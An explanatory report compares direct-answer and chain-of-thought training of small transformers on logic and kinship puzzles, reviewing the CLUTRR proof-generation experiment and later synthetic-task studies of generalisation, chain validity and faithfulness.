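# Writing out reasoning or answering directly: which training generalises better to harder logical problems

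## The two ways of training and what counts as a harder problem

Developers can train a language model, a computer program that continues text, to solve logical problems in two ways. *Direct-answer training* uses problems followed by their answers, so the model learns to answer immediately. *Chain-first training* puts a worked solution between the problem and the answer, so the model learns to write out the steps first. Researchers call these written steps a proof, a trace, a scratchpad or a chain of thought. In this report, *chain* refers to all of these.

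*Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (Gontier, Reddy and colleagues, 2020) found that small models did better on puzzles about family relations longer than any in training if they had never learned to write a proof. One would naturally expect the opposite, that practising the steps helps a model with harder problems. Whether the result should change that expectation depends a good deal on what the model is trained to write and what "harder" means.

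A simple example of a logical problem is whether A→D follows from A→B, B→C and C→D, where the arrow means "implies". It does, because A leads to B, B to C and C to D.

### Layers and written tokens

A model handles text as a series of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The model produces both a chain of reasoning and an answer in this way, which is called next-token prediction.

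Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at a given position using the previous layer's lists for that position and earlier ones. The designers fix the number of layers before training. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer question therefore makes the computation wider but no deeper, because information can move through only as many stages in a single pass as there are layers.

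Writing a token gets around this limit. The new token is added to the input, and the whole stack runs again. A model that writes twelve tokens before its answer has run the stack thirteen times when the answer appears, while a model that answers directly has run it once. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the gain as serial computation, in which one operation has to wait for the result of another, and which transformers otherwise lack, especially when they have few layers. The chain does more than add depth. *CoTFormer* (2023) likens it to running the same model repeatedly, but notes that each new token can look back directly at the earlier ones, so intermediate results stay available.

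In the A→D problem, a direct-answer model has to link A to B, B to C and C to D inside its layers before it writes anything. A chain-first model can look up one arrow at a time and write down each result. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) call the first approach vertical reasoning (also known as implicit reasoning) and the second horizontal reasoning. They note that six layers could in principle handle a chain of five steps, with one step per layer. A model may therefore have enough layers to solve a problem as short as this one in a single pass, but training may not get it to do so.

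### What each kind of training rewards

Maltoni and Ferrara train models on problems of almost exactly this form, with the rules in shuffled order. Cut down from their five rules to three, the training text under the two regimes looks like this:

```
direct-answer:   C→D, A→B, B→C | A→D     1
chain-first:     C→D, A→B, B→C | A→D     A→B, B→C, C→D - 1
```

The 1 means the conclusion follows. If the first rule were C→K instead, the chain would run A→B, B→C, C→K and the last token would be 0.

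Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to raise the probability of the target text. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, write the quantity to be maximised for each regime as follows, with the vertical bar read as "given":

- direct-answer: log p(answer | question)
- chain-first: log p(chain | question) + log p(answer | chain, question)

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so the first term of the chain-first objective is a sum with one entry for each token of the chain. In Maltoni and Ferrara's models, every character is a token, so the chain-first target above has thirteen tokens (not counting spaces), twelve of them before the answer. The model is therefore trained to predict commas, arrows and the order of the rules as well as whether A→D follows. The answer still has its own term, but the same parameters must also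 fit the other twelve.

The answer term has also become much easier, because a model given a correct chain needs to do little more than check that the chain arrives at D. The inference is now in the first term, which covers producing the chain. A model can therefore reach a high log p(answer | chain, question) and still be poor at producing the chain.

Training partly hides that weakness, because the model always sees the correct chain up to the token it has to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish this practice, called teacher forcing, from what happens at test time, when the model has to continue from its own output. If it writes A→B and then, wrongly, B→K, it hasn't been trained to continue from there, and one mistake can lead to others. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias, and *Generalization in Generation* (2019) attributes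 it to the fact that the model is never trained on its own predictions. A model that answers directly with a single token avoids the problem, because it has no earlier output of its own to continue from.

Actual experiments differ slightly from the two formulas. Gontier and colleagues sum the log-probabilities over the entire text, including the story and the question, whereas Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, count only the text after the question. Gontier and colleagues' "no-proof" model writes the word "none" in place of the proof, then gives its answer as a full sentence.

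Researchers also have to choose the form of the chain, since the problem does not dictate it. Maltoni and Ferrara's chain puts the given rules in order. Gontier and colleagues used proofs that derive each new fact from two known ones, and they wrote these proofs both forward and backward. Forward chaining derives new facts from the given ones until it reaches the answer. For the small problem this gives "since A→B and B→C, then A→C; since A→C and C→D, then A→D". Backward chaining starts from the conclusion and works back to the given facts, which gives "since A→C and C→D, then A→D; since A→B and B→C, then A→C". The sentences are the same, but in the backward version the conclusion is in the first one, so the model must commit to it before writing any of the support. In the forward version the conclusion comes last, and its distance from the start grows with the length of the proof. "Chain-first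 training" therefore covers several methods, and a bad result for one need not apply to the others.

### Five meanings of "harder"

The simplest way to make a problem harder is to require more steps. A problem's *depth* is the number of inference steps it needs, and *length generalisation* is success on problems that need more steps than any in training. Tong and colleagues train on statements with proofs up to the median length and test on statements with longer proofs. Gontier and colleagues train on puzzles with two, four and six given facts and test on every size from two to ten. Sizes three and five test interpolation because they fall between the training sizes. Only sizes seven to ten, which are larger than any in training, test extrapolation and so measure length generalisation.

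Even depth is measured in different ways. Maltoni and Ferrara count the rules used, which gives the A→D problem three steps, while Gontier and colleagues count the new facts derived, which gives it two. Tong and colleagues count the distinct states that a proof passes through, including dead ends that their proof search had to back out of. Deeper problems also tend to differ in other ways. In the family puzzles, every extra step adds a sentence to the story, so deeper problems are also longer. Maltoni and Ferrara avoid this by always giving five rules and varying the number needed from one to five.

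A problem can instead stay the same length but involve *new entities*. Pengmei and colleagues build a world of 1,000 entities and teach the model simple facts about all of them. The training problems that require combining facts use only 90 per cent of the entities, and the test problems use the other 10 per cent. Similarly, a model might learn the arrows P→Q, Q→R and R→S separately and practise joining arrows between other letters, but never have to join these three in training. The model must also recall the facts from training because the question does not state them, whereas the A→D problem states all the facts needed.

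A third kind of harder problem requires *new combinations of known steps*, which is close to what researchers call systematic generalisation. Gontier and colleagues arranged their data so that every fact in the test puzzles also occurred in training. Depending on the size of the puzzle, between 51 and 73 per cent of the individual proof steps also occurred in training, but no complete proof did for puzzles above the smallest size.

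Adding *distractors*, facts that the solution doesn't use, can also make a problem harder. Adding E→F to the A→D problem gives the model an extra fact to ignore. Adding B→K causes more trouble, because a solver working forward now reaches B and finds two arrows, only one of which leads towards D. A solver working backward from D still reaches C, B and A without having to choose. Maltoni and Ferrara cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which medium-sized pretrained models struggled with distractors on two-step problems until they had further training. The crowd-written stories in one version of Gontier and colleagues' puzzles have a similar effect, because they include details that have no bearing on who is related to whom, such as a grandmother's fondness for picking berries.

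Finally, a task can contain a *wider variety of problems*. Tong and colleagues call this breadth and measure it as the number of distinct statements of a given size, where size is the number of basic letters. They count p→q and q→p as one statement, since renaming the letters turns either into the other, but count p→p separately. A task containing only unbroken chains of arrows is narrow however long the chains are, because renaming and reordering reduce all the three-rule problems to very few. The number of distinct statements grows quickly once the task includes "and", "or" and "not".

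Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from conflating these senses of "harder". Pengmei and colleagues found chain-first training ahead on most of their tasks, and Gontier and colleagues found direct-answer training ahead on theirs. These findings can both be true, because the first concerns unfamiliar entities at a fixed number of steps and the second concerns problems with more steps. Tong and colleagues say that length is only one kind of shift between training and test, and that changes in notation or logical structure would test something else. A claim that one kind of training "generalises better" is incomplete without a description of how the problems got harder.

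### Training is not prompting

Much of what people know about chains of thought comes from experiments that don't train a model to write out its reasoning. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks an already trained model to think step by step, which changes the input but not the model's weights. Comparing its answers with and without this request shows how much that model gains from writing out its reasoning at test time, but not what it would have learned from different training data.

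The same caution applies when an experimenter makes a model that has learned to write chains answer at once, which it never practised. Its score is therefore little evidence of how a model trained only to answer directly would perform. Comparing the two kinds of training requires two models that start out the same and differ only in the target text they are trained on, as in the experiments by Pengmei and colleagues.

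### Right answers and valid chains

A direct-answer model can be marked only on its answer. A chain-first model can also be marked on *chain validity*, which means that every written step follows from the given facts and the steps before it. Either can be right without the other. In the small problem, "A→B, B→K, K→D - 1" gives the right answer but uses two rules that weren't given, while "A→B, B→C, C→D - 0" is a valid chain with the wrong answer. If the only possible answers are yes and no, and both are equally common, a model can also get about half the answers right by guessing, but it would guess a valid chain less often.

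Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. Tong and colleagues, whose main results score only the final true-or-false verdict, also checked the written proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. They found that some correct verdicts lacked a valid proof. Pengmei and colleagues found that early in training, models often answered correctly while skipping or contradicting their own steps. The opposite happened on a task that asks for the one entity meeting several conditions. With two conditions and unfamiliar entities, 93 per cent of the reasoning chains were correct, but only 1 per cent of the answers were.

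The scoring rules also vary in strictness. Gontier and colleagues accept any proof whose steps obey the rules of kinship and use only facts from the story or from earlier steps. Pengmei and colleagues require the chain to match the reference chain in order, so a sound argument in another order counts as a failure. Maltoni and Ferrara count a problem as solved only if every token of the output is right. Under this last rule, a chain-first model has many more chances to fail than a direct-answer model that outputs a single token, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

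Gontier and colleagues also gave their models the true proof and asked only for the answer, which helps to locate a failure by isolating the second term of the chain-first objective. If a model does well with the true proof but badly when it must write its own, it has trouble producing chains. If it does badly in both cases, it has trouble using them too. Even a valid chain followed by the right answer may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Gontier and colleagues thought their proof-writing models might have reached their answers separately from the proofs.

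## The 2020 kinship experiment

The puzzles in the 2020 experiment come from *CLUTRR*, a set of test problems about invented families. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that turns a few family relationships into a short story and asks for another that the story doesn't state. The program also supplies a proof for every puzzle, but Sinha and colleagues didn't train their own models on these proofs. Gontier and colleagues, a group that includes Sinha, wanted to know whether a model would reason better if it learned to write them.

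### The puzzle and its five formats

The program generates a random family tree and fills in every relationship that follows from the rules of kinship. It then picks one relationship as the answer and replaces it with two facts that together imply it. It keeps replacing one fact with two others in the same way until it has enough facts for a story. Every rule combines exactly two facts, so a puzzle with k facts takes k − 1 steps. Gontier and colleagues call k the *level* of the puzzle.

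In their worked example, which is at level 3, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister, and Gregorio is Natasha's brother. The question is how Florence is related to Betty. Florence is Betty's granddaughter, and showing this takes two steps.

Each story is either templated or crowd-written. A *templated* story states every fact in one of five stock wordings. A *crowd-written* story uses sentences by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whom Sinha and colleagues asked to turn bare facts into a narrative. They collected 6,016 passages, each covering one to three facts, and joined passages to make longer stories. In the crowd-written version of the example, Betty goes berry-picking with her son's daughter, and the next sentence gives the girl's name as Natasha. The word "granddaughter" never appears, so a model has to extract the fact that Natasha is Betty's granddaughter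 before it can combine it with other facts. The question, proof and answer use the stock wordings in both styles.

Crowd workers under time pressure solved more than 70 per cent of the puzzles with up to three facts, but only 40 to 50 per cent of those with four to six. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved all the puzzles.

Gontier and colleagues trained models on four kinds of proof, plus a format with no proof. With the names cut to initials, the five targets for the example are:

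```
short             G brother of N + N granddaughter of B → G grandson of B
                  F sister of G + G grandson of B → F granddaughter of B

short, reversed   F sister of G + G grandson of B → F granddaughter of B
                  G brother of N + N granddaughter of B → G grandson of B

long              G brother of N + N granddaughter of B → G grandson of B
                  F sister of G + G brother of N → F sister of N
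                  F sister of N + N granddaughter of B → F granddaughter of B

long, reversed    F sister of N + N granddaughter of B → F granddaughter of B
                  F sister of G + G brother of N → F sister of N
                  G brother of N + N granddaughter of B → G grandson of B

no proof          none
```

Each line of the actual training text is a full sentence of the form "since … and …, then …". All five formats end with the same answer, "Florence is the granddaughter of Betty".

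A short proof contains only the k − 1 steps that the puzzle needs. CLUTRR's proofs start with the answer, so the "reversed" version is the original, and Gontier and colleagues flipped it to get the forward version.

A long proof comes from an exhaustive search through pairs of known facts, including each fact turned round (if Florence is Gregorio's sister, then Gregorio is Florence's brother). The search records whatever follows from each pair and stops when it has linked the two people in the question. The proof can therefore contain steps that the answer doesn't depend on. In the example, the long proof reaches the answer through Florence being Natasha's sister and never uses its first step, that Gregorio is Betty's grandson. The reversed long proof lists the same steps from last to first. The authors class it as backward chaining because it starts from the answer, although the search that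 produced it ran forward.

### Names that leaked

In the first results, on CLUTRR's original test sets, models scored about 99 per cent at the levels they had trained on (2, 4 and 6) and about 0 per cent at every other level. They failed even at level 3, which is easier than levels 4 and 6, so length alone could not explain the failures.

The cause was the characters' first names. At levels 2, 4 and 6, the people in the test stories had also appeared in that level's training stories, usually in the same facts. At the other levels, most of the people were new to the models. The models did well with familiar names and failed with unfamiliar ones, so their scores were a poor measure of reasoning.

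Gontier and colleagues then built a second test set that used only people from the training stories but mostly new facts about them. Models failed on that too. CLUTRR has 272 people and 20 relationship types, which allows about 1.5 million facts (272 × 272 × 20). The researchers suspected that the models could not learn to represent so many people well.

For the main experiments, they replaced the names with placeholders drawn at random from a pool of 20. Counted the same way, this leaves about 8,000 possible facts, few enough for the training data to include every fact in the test puzzles. Sinha and colleagues had always intended the names as placeholders and had made a similar substitution in their own experiments.

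The table gives the share of each test set's parts that also occurred in training.

| | Original names | Known names, new facts | Twenty placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% at levels 2, 4 and 6; 21–36% at others | 100% | 100% |
| Facts | 100% at levels 2, 4 and 6; under 1% at others | 6–15% | 100% |
| Single proof steps | nearly all at levels 2, 4 and 6; none at others | 0–2% | 51–73% |
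| Complete proofs | nearly all at level 2; none above | 2% at level 2; none above | 16% at level 2; none above |

(A level-2 proof has only one step, so one would expect the last two rows to agree at that level. They do for the first two test sets but not for the third, and the authors give no reason.)

A NeurIPS reviewer of Gontier and colleagues' paper asked why a model that had seen every fact in training couldn't simply state the answer. The placeholders prevent this because they stand for different people in different stories. Person 3 may be person 7's sister in one story but not in the next, so the model has to get the relationship from the story it is given.

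The substitution makes the test easier in one respect, because the models no longer have to cope with new people or new facts, which the second test set suggested they could not do. The test still measures whether they can handle new combinations and greater depth.

### Training and answers

The main models were five-layer decoders, which are transformers that read and write a single sequence of text. Gontier and colleagues trained them from scratch on the puzzles alone. The models for templated stories had about 2.5 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 90 tokens. Those for crowd-written stories had about 3.5 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,800 tokens. There were ten models to compare, one for each combination of the five formats and two story styles.

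The training set contained 300,000 puzzles, and the test set contained 10,000 at each level. Training puzzles took up to five steps, while test puzzles took up to nine. As a baseline, the authors also scored a rule that ignores the story and names whichever relationship was most common in training for the two people in the question.

On templated stories, all the models except those using short proofs did well up to level 6, including at levels 3 and 5, which they had not trained on. From level 7 upward, accuracy fell in every format, including the one without proofs.

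The no-proof model tended to do best on these stories. Gontier and colleagues wrote in the slides for their talk, "Generating a proof makes it harder to extrapolate." None of the models extrapolated well, so this is a claim about which model's performance fell less.

On crowd-written stories, no format generalised properly, and accuracy fell roughly linearly as the level rose. The authors attributed this to the extra work of extracting the relationships from the prose. Sinha and colleagues found evidence for a similar explanation. Their text-reading models did much worse than a network that received the facts directly as a graph, but nearly matched it when the test stories reused the wordings from training. The finding in favour of direct answers comes from the templated stories, where the relationships are easy to extract.

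Sinha and colleagues had already found a decline with length. They trained several kinds of model on puzzles with two and three facts, then tested them on puzzles with up to ten. All the models got steadily worse, including the graph network. These models picked a relationship from a fixed list and wrote no text, so having to write a proof can't be the only reason that longer kinship puzzles are hard.

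Among the models that wrote proofs, those that wrote the steps in reverse order generally gave better answers than those that wrote them forward, except for long proofs on crowd-written stories. Long proofs generally led to better answers than short ones, except for reversed proofs on templated stories.

The advantage of reversed proofs fits fairly well with the success of the no-proof model. A reversed proof starts with the answer, so at level 10 the model has to do eight of the nine steps internally before it writes its first sentence. It is therefore doing nearly the same job as the no-proof model and adding the explanation afterwards. Only the forward-proof model can use its written steps to reach the answer, and on templated stories it did worse than both of the others. Later experiments vary the order and content of the chain more systematically.

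### Whether the proofs were valid

Gontier and colleagues used a program to check validity, and a single faulty sentence makes the whole proof invalid.

The ranking for validity partly reversed the ranking for answers. Forward proofs were easier to generate correctly than reversed ones, although reversed ones gave better answers. The paper attributes this to models being more likely to get the first step of a proof right than the last. In a reversed proof, the first step contains the answer, so the model can copy it correctly even if the supporting steps that follow are invalid. In a forward proof, the answer depends on the last step, which errors in any earlier step can affect.

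Long proofs were easier to generate than short ones. This surprised the authors, because longer sequences are usually harder for a language model. They suggest that the exhaustive search follows a regular procedure that a model can imitate, whereas the short proof involves more arbitrary choices about which facts to combine.

The models had trouble writing valid proofs of any kind at levels absent from training, which were levels 3, 5 and 7 to 10. Most proofs were invalid on crowd-written stories. Yet most formats still gave right answers at levels 3 and 5 on templated stories, so the models were often reaching the right relationship without a valid proof.

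For long proofs, though, the strict rule may exaggerate this mismatch, because an invalid long proof can contain a valid short one. If a model began the long proof above by wrongly stating that Gregorio is Betty's nephew, the checker would reject the whole proof, even though the other two steps still establish that Florence is Betty's granddaughter.

### Giving the models the true proof

When Gontier and colleagues supplied the true proof, the no-proof model still received the word "none" in place of a proof, so its score should not have changed. If bad proofs were lowering the other models' scores, correct proofs should have let those models outperform the no-proof model.

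Up to level 6, every proof-trained model beat the no-proof model, both at the trained levels and at the untrained levels 3 and 5. On crowd-written stories, the proof-trained models also beat it at levels 7 to 10. For templated stories at those higher levels, the authors claim only that the proof-trained models did better with the true proof than with their own, not that they beat the no-proof model.

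Accuracy also continued to fall with length, which is odd because the true proof contains the answer. A model needs only to copy the conclusion of the first sentence if the proof is reversed, or of the last sentence if it runs forward. A NeurIPS reviewer of Gontier and colleagues' paper asked why even the forward case wasn't easy.

The authors hypothesise that transformers rely heavily on where the answer appears in the text and have trouble copying it from positions they never had to copy from in training. This would also explain why reversed proofs are easier to use, since the answer's position then depends only on the length of the story, not on the length of the proof as well.

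### Larger models and other designs

The model had five layers and 2.5 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that typical language models had 100 million parameters or more. Gontier and colleagues ran three additional checks.

In the first, they trained a 20-layer model with about 145 million parameters on templated stories with reversed short proofs. It generalised almost exactly as well as the small model trained on the same data, and no better than the small model trained without proofs. This is good evidence that the proof-writing model was not failing merely for lack of size. But the authors did not report a large no-proof model, so the check leaves open how much a direct-answer model would gain from 15 extra layers. This matters because such a model has to do most of its work within its layers, and levels 7 to 10 need more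 steps than the small model has layers. (A model could in principle combine several pairs of facts in the same layer, so five layers need not mean a limit of five steps.)

The second check used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with about 125 million parameters, on the crowd-written stories. Gontier and colleagues compared copies that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text with copies that started from scratch. The pretrained copies generally did better after further training on the puzzles. Pretraining helped with reversed short proofs and with no proof, but the gain with forward short proofs was negligible by comparison, so the proof format still made a difference in a pretrained model.

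The third model had 5.22 million parameters and two five-layer parts, an encoder that reads the story and question and a decoder that writes the proof and answer. It did badly at levels 3 and 5 as well as at levels 7 to 10, so even the success on intermediate levels does not hold for every kind of transformer.

### Do the models have efficient internal reasoning strategies?

In their abstract, Gontier and colleagues conclude from the no-proof result that transformers have "efficient internal reasoning strategies that are harder to interpret". The experiment supports part of this conclusion.

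On templated stories, the no-proof model answered well at levels 3 and 5, although it had not trained on puzzles of those sizes. No complete proof at those levels appeared in the training data, so the model was not recalling whole puzzles. It must have somehow combined facts from the story internally.

The experiment doesn't show how the model combined the facts. It may have silently derived the same intermediate facts as a written proof, but kinship problems also allow other methods. In the example, a model could count sisters and brothers as the same generation and a granddaughter as two generations down, which places Florence two generations below Betty. Since Florence is female, the answer is "granddaughter", and the model never has to work out that Gregorio is Betty's grandson. This is a real inference, and arguably an efficient one, but it doesn't follow the steps of the written proof.

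A model could also rely on cruder cues. Sinha and colleagues found that several of their text-reading models improved when the stories contained facts that the answer didn't need. They suggested that the models were using hints in the added text, such as a character's gender.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Gontier and colleagues' paper called the success of the no-proof model "really worrying" and asked what the model was doing. The reviewer suggested tracking its attention, which shows the earlier words it draws on at each point. The published experiments measure only the models' output. Other researchers have since looked for the circuits inside direct-answer models.

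The word "efficient" has even less support. The authors compared accuracy, not how much computation each model needed, and the only clear saving is that the no-proof model writes less text. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Reasoning with Transformer Language Models*, the first author of the 2020 work, Angelard-Gontier (2023), repeats the claim about hard-to-interpret internal strategies but leaves out "efficient".

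The no-proof model may also have done better because the other models' own invalid proofs hurt their answers, as the authors suspected. The test with true proofs largely supports this up to level 6, where the ranking of the models reversed once the proofs were correct. In that range, the proof-trained models could use a correct proof but could not reliably write one. This explanation is less complete for templated stories from level 7 upward, where the models still struggled when given a correct proof.

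Text length may account for much of the rest. Going from level 6 to level 10 adds four facts to the story and four steps to a short proof, and each step mentions three facts. At level 10, a short-proof model's answer comes after 37 statements of fact, counting repeats, compared with at most 21 in training. A no-proof model's answer comes after 10, compared with at most 6. The two increases are proportionally about the same, but the short-proof model has to work across 16 statements' worth of unfamiliar positions and the no-proof model across only four. If these transformers handle unfamiliar positions as badly as the authors think, direct-answer training has an advantage on long puzzles that has little to do with reasoning.

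The experiment's narrowness also limits what it can show about transformers in general. One reviewer of Gontier and colleagues' paper worried that the conclusions might apply to this proof-writing task more than to reasoning. Another argued that most of the words in the templated stories merely separate the facts, so the model is in effect reading a list of triples (person, relationship, person). The reviewers eventually agreed that the paper's main claims were sound, but found parts of the discussion potentially misleading, especially on the connection to natural language.

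Newer models don't show the same pattern on CLUTRR. In *PBEBench* (2025), open models built to reason in writing before they answer generally beat other open models by a fairly small margin. Two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family did best at medium reasoning effort, mainly because at the higher setting they more often failed to finish their reasoning and gave no answer. *PBEBench* prompted the models without training them on the puzzles, so their scores can't show which kind of training generalises better.

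Gontier and colleagues also warned that if a model can answer so well without a proof, a model that does write proofs might produce them separately from the computation behind its answer. The proofs would then give readers "a false sense of explainability".

The warning is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the authors' other explanation. Invalid proofs can lower a model's accuracy only if its answers depend on the proofs. The test with true proofs suggests that they do, at least partly, since changing the proof changed the accuracy. What one model does without proofs is also weak evidence of what a differently trained model does with them. Both explanations could still be partly true if a model copies from its proof when the answer is in a familiar place and relies on its own internal estimate when it isn't. Giving the models a well-formed proof of the wrong relationship would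 have tested more directly whether their answers follow the proof, but the authors supplied only true proofs.

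## Small models trained from scratch on synthetic tasks

The 2020 kinship models started with no knowledge of language. Several later groups also trained models from scratch, but on simpler puzzles, all generated by a program. They trained some models on written-out reasoning and others on answers alone. In most of these experiments, the models trained on reasoning did better, often by a wide margin.

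The main advantage of training from scratch on synthetic tasks is that the experimenter knows every fact the model has seen and can withhold exactly one kind of combination. A model already trained on web text has read many worked solutions, so it has seen written-out reasoning even if its further training uses answers alone. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, add that training data and model size also affect the performance of large models, which makes the contribution of the written-out reasoning hard to isolate.

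Small models are also quick to retrain. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, completed more than 3,300 training runs in little over a day on seven graphics processors. With models this small, the same set-up can fail completely or succeed perfectly depending on its random starting values, so they average every result over ten runs.

These results may not carry over to other models. Maltoni and Ferrara caution that a small transformer's ability to solve a logical problem doesn't imply that larger models solve it the same way. Pengmei and colleagues note that they tested only one model size and that their experiments don't show how pretraining on ordinary language would change the effect of chains.

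### New entities at the same number of steps

Pengmei and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison. Both kinds of model had 12 layers and trained for up to 200,000 steps. There were four tasks:

- *Comparison* asks which of several entities has the highest or lowest value of some attribute, such as height. The chain lists their values.
- *Sorting* asks for the entities in order of value. The chain lists each entity with its value.
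- *Composition* follows a series of relations from a starting entity, for example from Alice to her employer, then to the city of its head office. The chain names the entities in between.
- *Intersection* asks for the one entity that meets several conditions. The chain lists all the entities that meet each condition.

The models had to recall the facts from training, and all of them scored 1.00 on problems about familiar entities. The table gives their scores on entities that had appeared in training only in single facts.

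| Task | Chain-first answers | Direct answers | Correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 3 entities | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Sorting, 3 entities | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Sorting, 4 entities | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Composition, 2 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Intersection, 2 conditions | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Intersection, 3 conditions | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The gap is largest on composition, where the chain-first model generalised within 3,000 training steps and the direct-answer model never did. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. A standard transformer looks up single facts in its early layers, so the entity linking the two facts appears only as an output of those layers. The second look-up then has to happen in later layers, which have their own weights and represent entities differently. Writing the entity down avoids this problem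 because the entity becomes an input to the first layer, and the model can look it up like any other. Transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer can learn to combine unfamiliar facts without writing anything, but only after very long training.

Comparison doesn't have this difficulty because the look-ups don't depend on one another. A model can do them all in the same early layers and compare the results later, which probably explains why the direct-answer model did well on this task.

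Sorting also allows independent look-ups, yet the direct-answer model scored only 0.18. The score gives partial credit for each entity in the right place, so listing the three named entities in random order would earn about 0.33 on average. The model's lower score suggests that it often failed to repeat the three names given in the question.

Writing a chain did not help on intersection. Pengmei and colleagues tried several layouts, and in the simplest one the model listed the candidates for each condition and then answered. Every list was right, but only 1 per cent of the answers were. The model still had to find the one name common to all the lists, and this chain doesn't break that job into smaller steps. Asking for a count of the common entities after the lists did not correct the answers, and asking for it before the lists made the chains wrong as well.

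The training data may have made intersection even harder. The answer to every training problem came from the familiar 90 per cent of entities, so a model could learn never to answer with any of the other 10 per cent. On comparison and sorting, the question names the candidates, so a model is less likely to learn this.

The benefit of chains also depends on the architecture. Mamba, a model without a transformer's attention mechanism, failed at comparing unfamiliar entities under both kinds of training, although it compared familiar ones perfectly and had about as many parameters as the transformer.

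### Learning curves

The comparison scores in the table are close partly because they come from the end of training on a large data set. Pengmei and colleagues were studying *grokking*, in which a model first memorises its training data and only much later, and rather suddenly, begins to solve new problems. They fitted the accuracy on unfamiliar entities with an S-shaped curve:

```
accuracy at step t = L / (1 + exp(−s × (log10 t − log10 t0)))
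```

Here L is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, t0 is the training step at which it reaches half the ceiling, and s is the steepness of the rise. For picking the highest of three values, the fits at the largest amount of data are:

| | L | s | t0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-first | 0.948 | 5.82 | 12,000 |
| Direct-answer | 0.993 | 4.56 | 65,000 |

Putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.92 with chains and 0.37 without them after 50,000 steps, but 0.95 and 0.90 after 200,000. Someone who stopped training early would conclude that chains were essential for this task, although their advantage is small after longer training.

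The amount of data matters just as much. The largest training sets had 12.6 combined problems for each individual fact, and the smallest 3.6. With the smallest set, the fitted ceilings for the same task were 0.94 with chains and 0.60 without. For five entities, they were 0.92 and 0.27, while guessing among the five names would give 0.20.

Pengmei and colleagues claim that chain-first models reach a higher ceiling in every condition, but the fits above are an exception. Another fitted ceiling for direct answers is 1.052, which is impossible for an accuracy. The direct-answer curves are still rising when training ends, so their ceilings are partly extrapolated. When the researchers widened the range of values to include negative numbers, the direct-answer ceiling for three entities fell to 0.83, below the chain-first model's 0.95. The evidence doesn't settle whether direct-answer training would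 eventually catch up on comparison, but it does show that direct-answer training is much slower, by a factor of about five in the example above.

Chain-first training also slows down as problems grow. On sorting with the smallest data set, the halfway point rose from 86,000 steps for three entities to 200,000 for five. With more data, these fell to 55,000 and 118,000.

The paper compares the chain of reasoning to a chemical catalyst, which speeds up a reaction by lowering its energy barrier. On this analogy, the chain replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones, and a modest reduction in difficulty can save much training. The curves fit the data fairly well, but nobody measured the barriers, so the analogy describes the speed-up more than it explains it.

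### Right answers with wrong chains

For part of training, the chain-first models' answers were better than their chains. Pengmei and colleagues tracked this by measuring the share of problems where the answer was right but the chain was wrong. This share started near zero, because the models could not yet get either right. It then rose, and fell back to near zero late in training as the chains improved. It rose higher and took longer to fall for problems with more entities.

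The authors call this an "unfaithfulness gap" and suggest that the models find shortcuts to the answer before they learn to follow their own steps. They may be right, but the gap can also arise without shortcuts. Suppose three people have heights of 65, 72 and 68, and the model writes 64, 72 and 68. The chain is wrong, but the second person is still the tallest, so a model that relies entirely on its chain will answer correctly. For sorting, the answer can earn partial credit but the chain and answer scored together cannot, which widens the gap further.

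The measure is therefore better evidence about chain validity than about faithfulness, which would need a test with altered chains. Even so, a model whose training stops in the middle phase can give good answers with unreliable chains.

### New problems of the same size

In Maltoni and Ferrara's five-rule versions of the A→D problem, the direct-answer model has nothing to recall and only has to combine the rules it is given. About 469 billion possible problems have a conclusion that doesn't follow from the rules, which is too many to memorise. The test problems are new but the same size as the training problems.

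With chains, a two-layer model with about 144,000 parameters learned the task from 3,072 examples and solved almost all of 1,024 new problems. Only about a fifth of the training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, although a larger model succeeded about four times in five. Without chains, even a six-layer model trained on up to 150,000 examples did not learn the task. It got nearly everything right on the training problems but did little better than guessing on new ones, as one would expect from memorisation.

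The two models weren't perfectly matched, but the differences favoured the one that failed. It had more layers and far more examples. It also had more target tokens, with 150,000 single-token answers compared with about 71,000 tokens in the other model's 3,072 chains of 23 tokens each. Its six layers should have been enough for five steps. The researchers conclude that a yes-or-no answer is too weak a signal for the model to learn the method.

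In an earlier version of the task, direct-answer training had seemed to work. A two-layer model trained on 36,864 examples learned to answer new problems without chains, but the researchers found that it was counting letters. At that stage, every problem with the answer "yes" was an unbroken chain of five rules, which uses six different letters. They made the "no" problems by breaking the chain with an extra letter, which brought the total to seven. The model had no need to follow a single arrow. (A model trained with chains on the same data did follow the rules, as the researchers confirmed by examining its internal circuits.)

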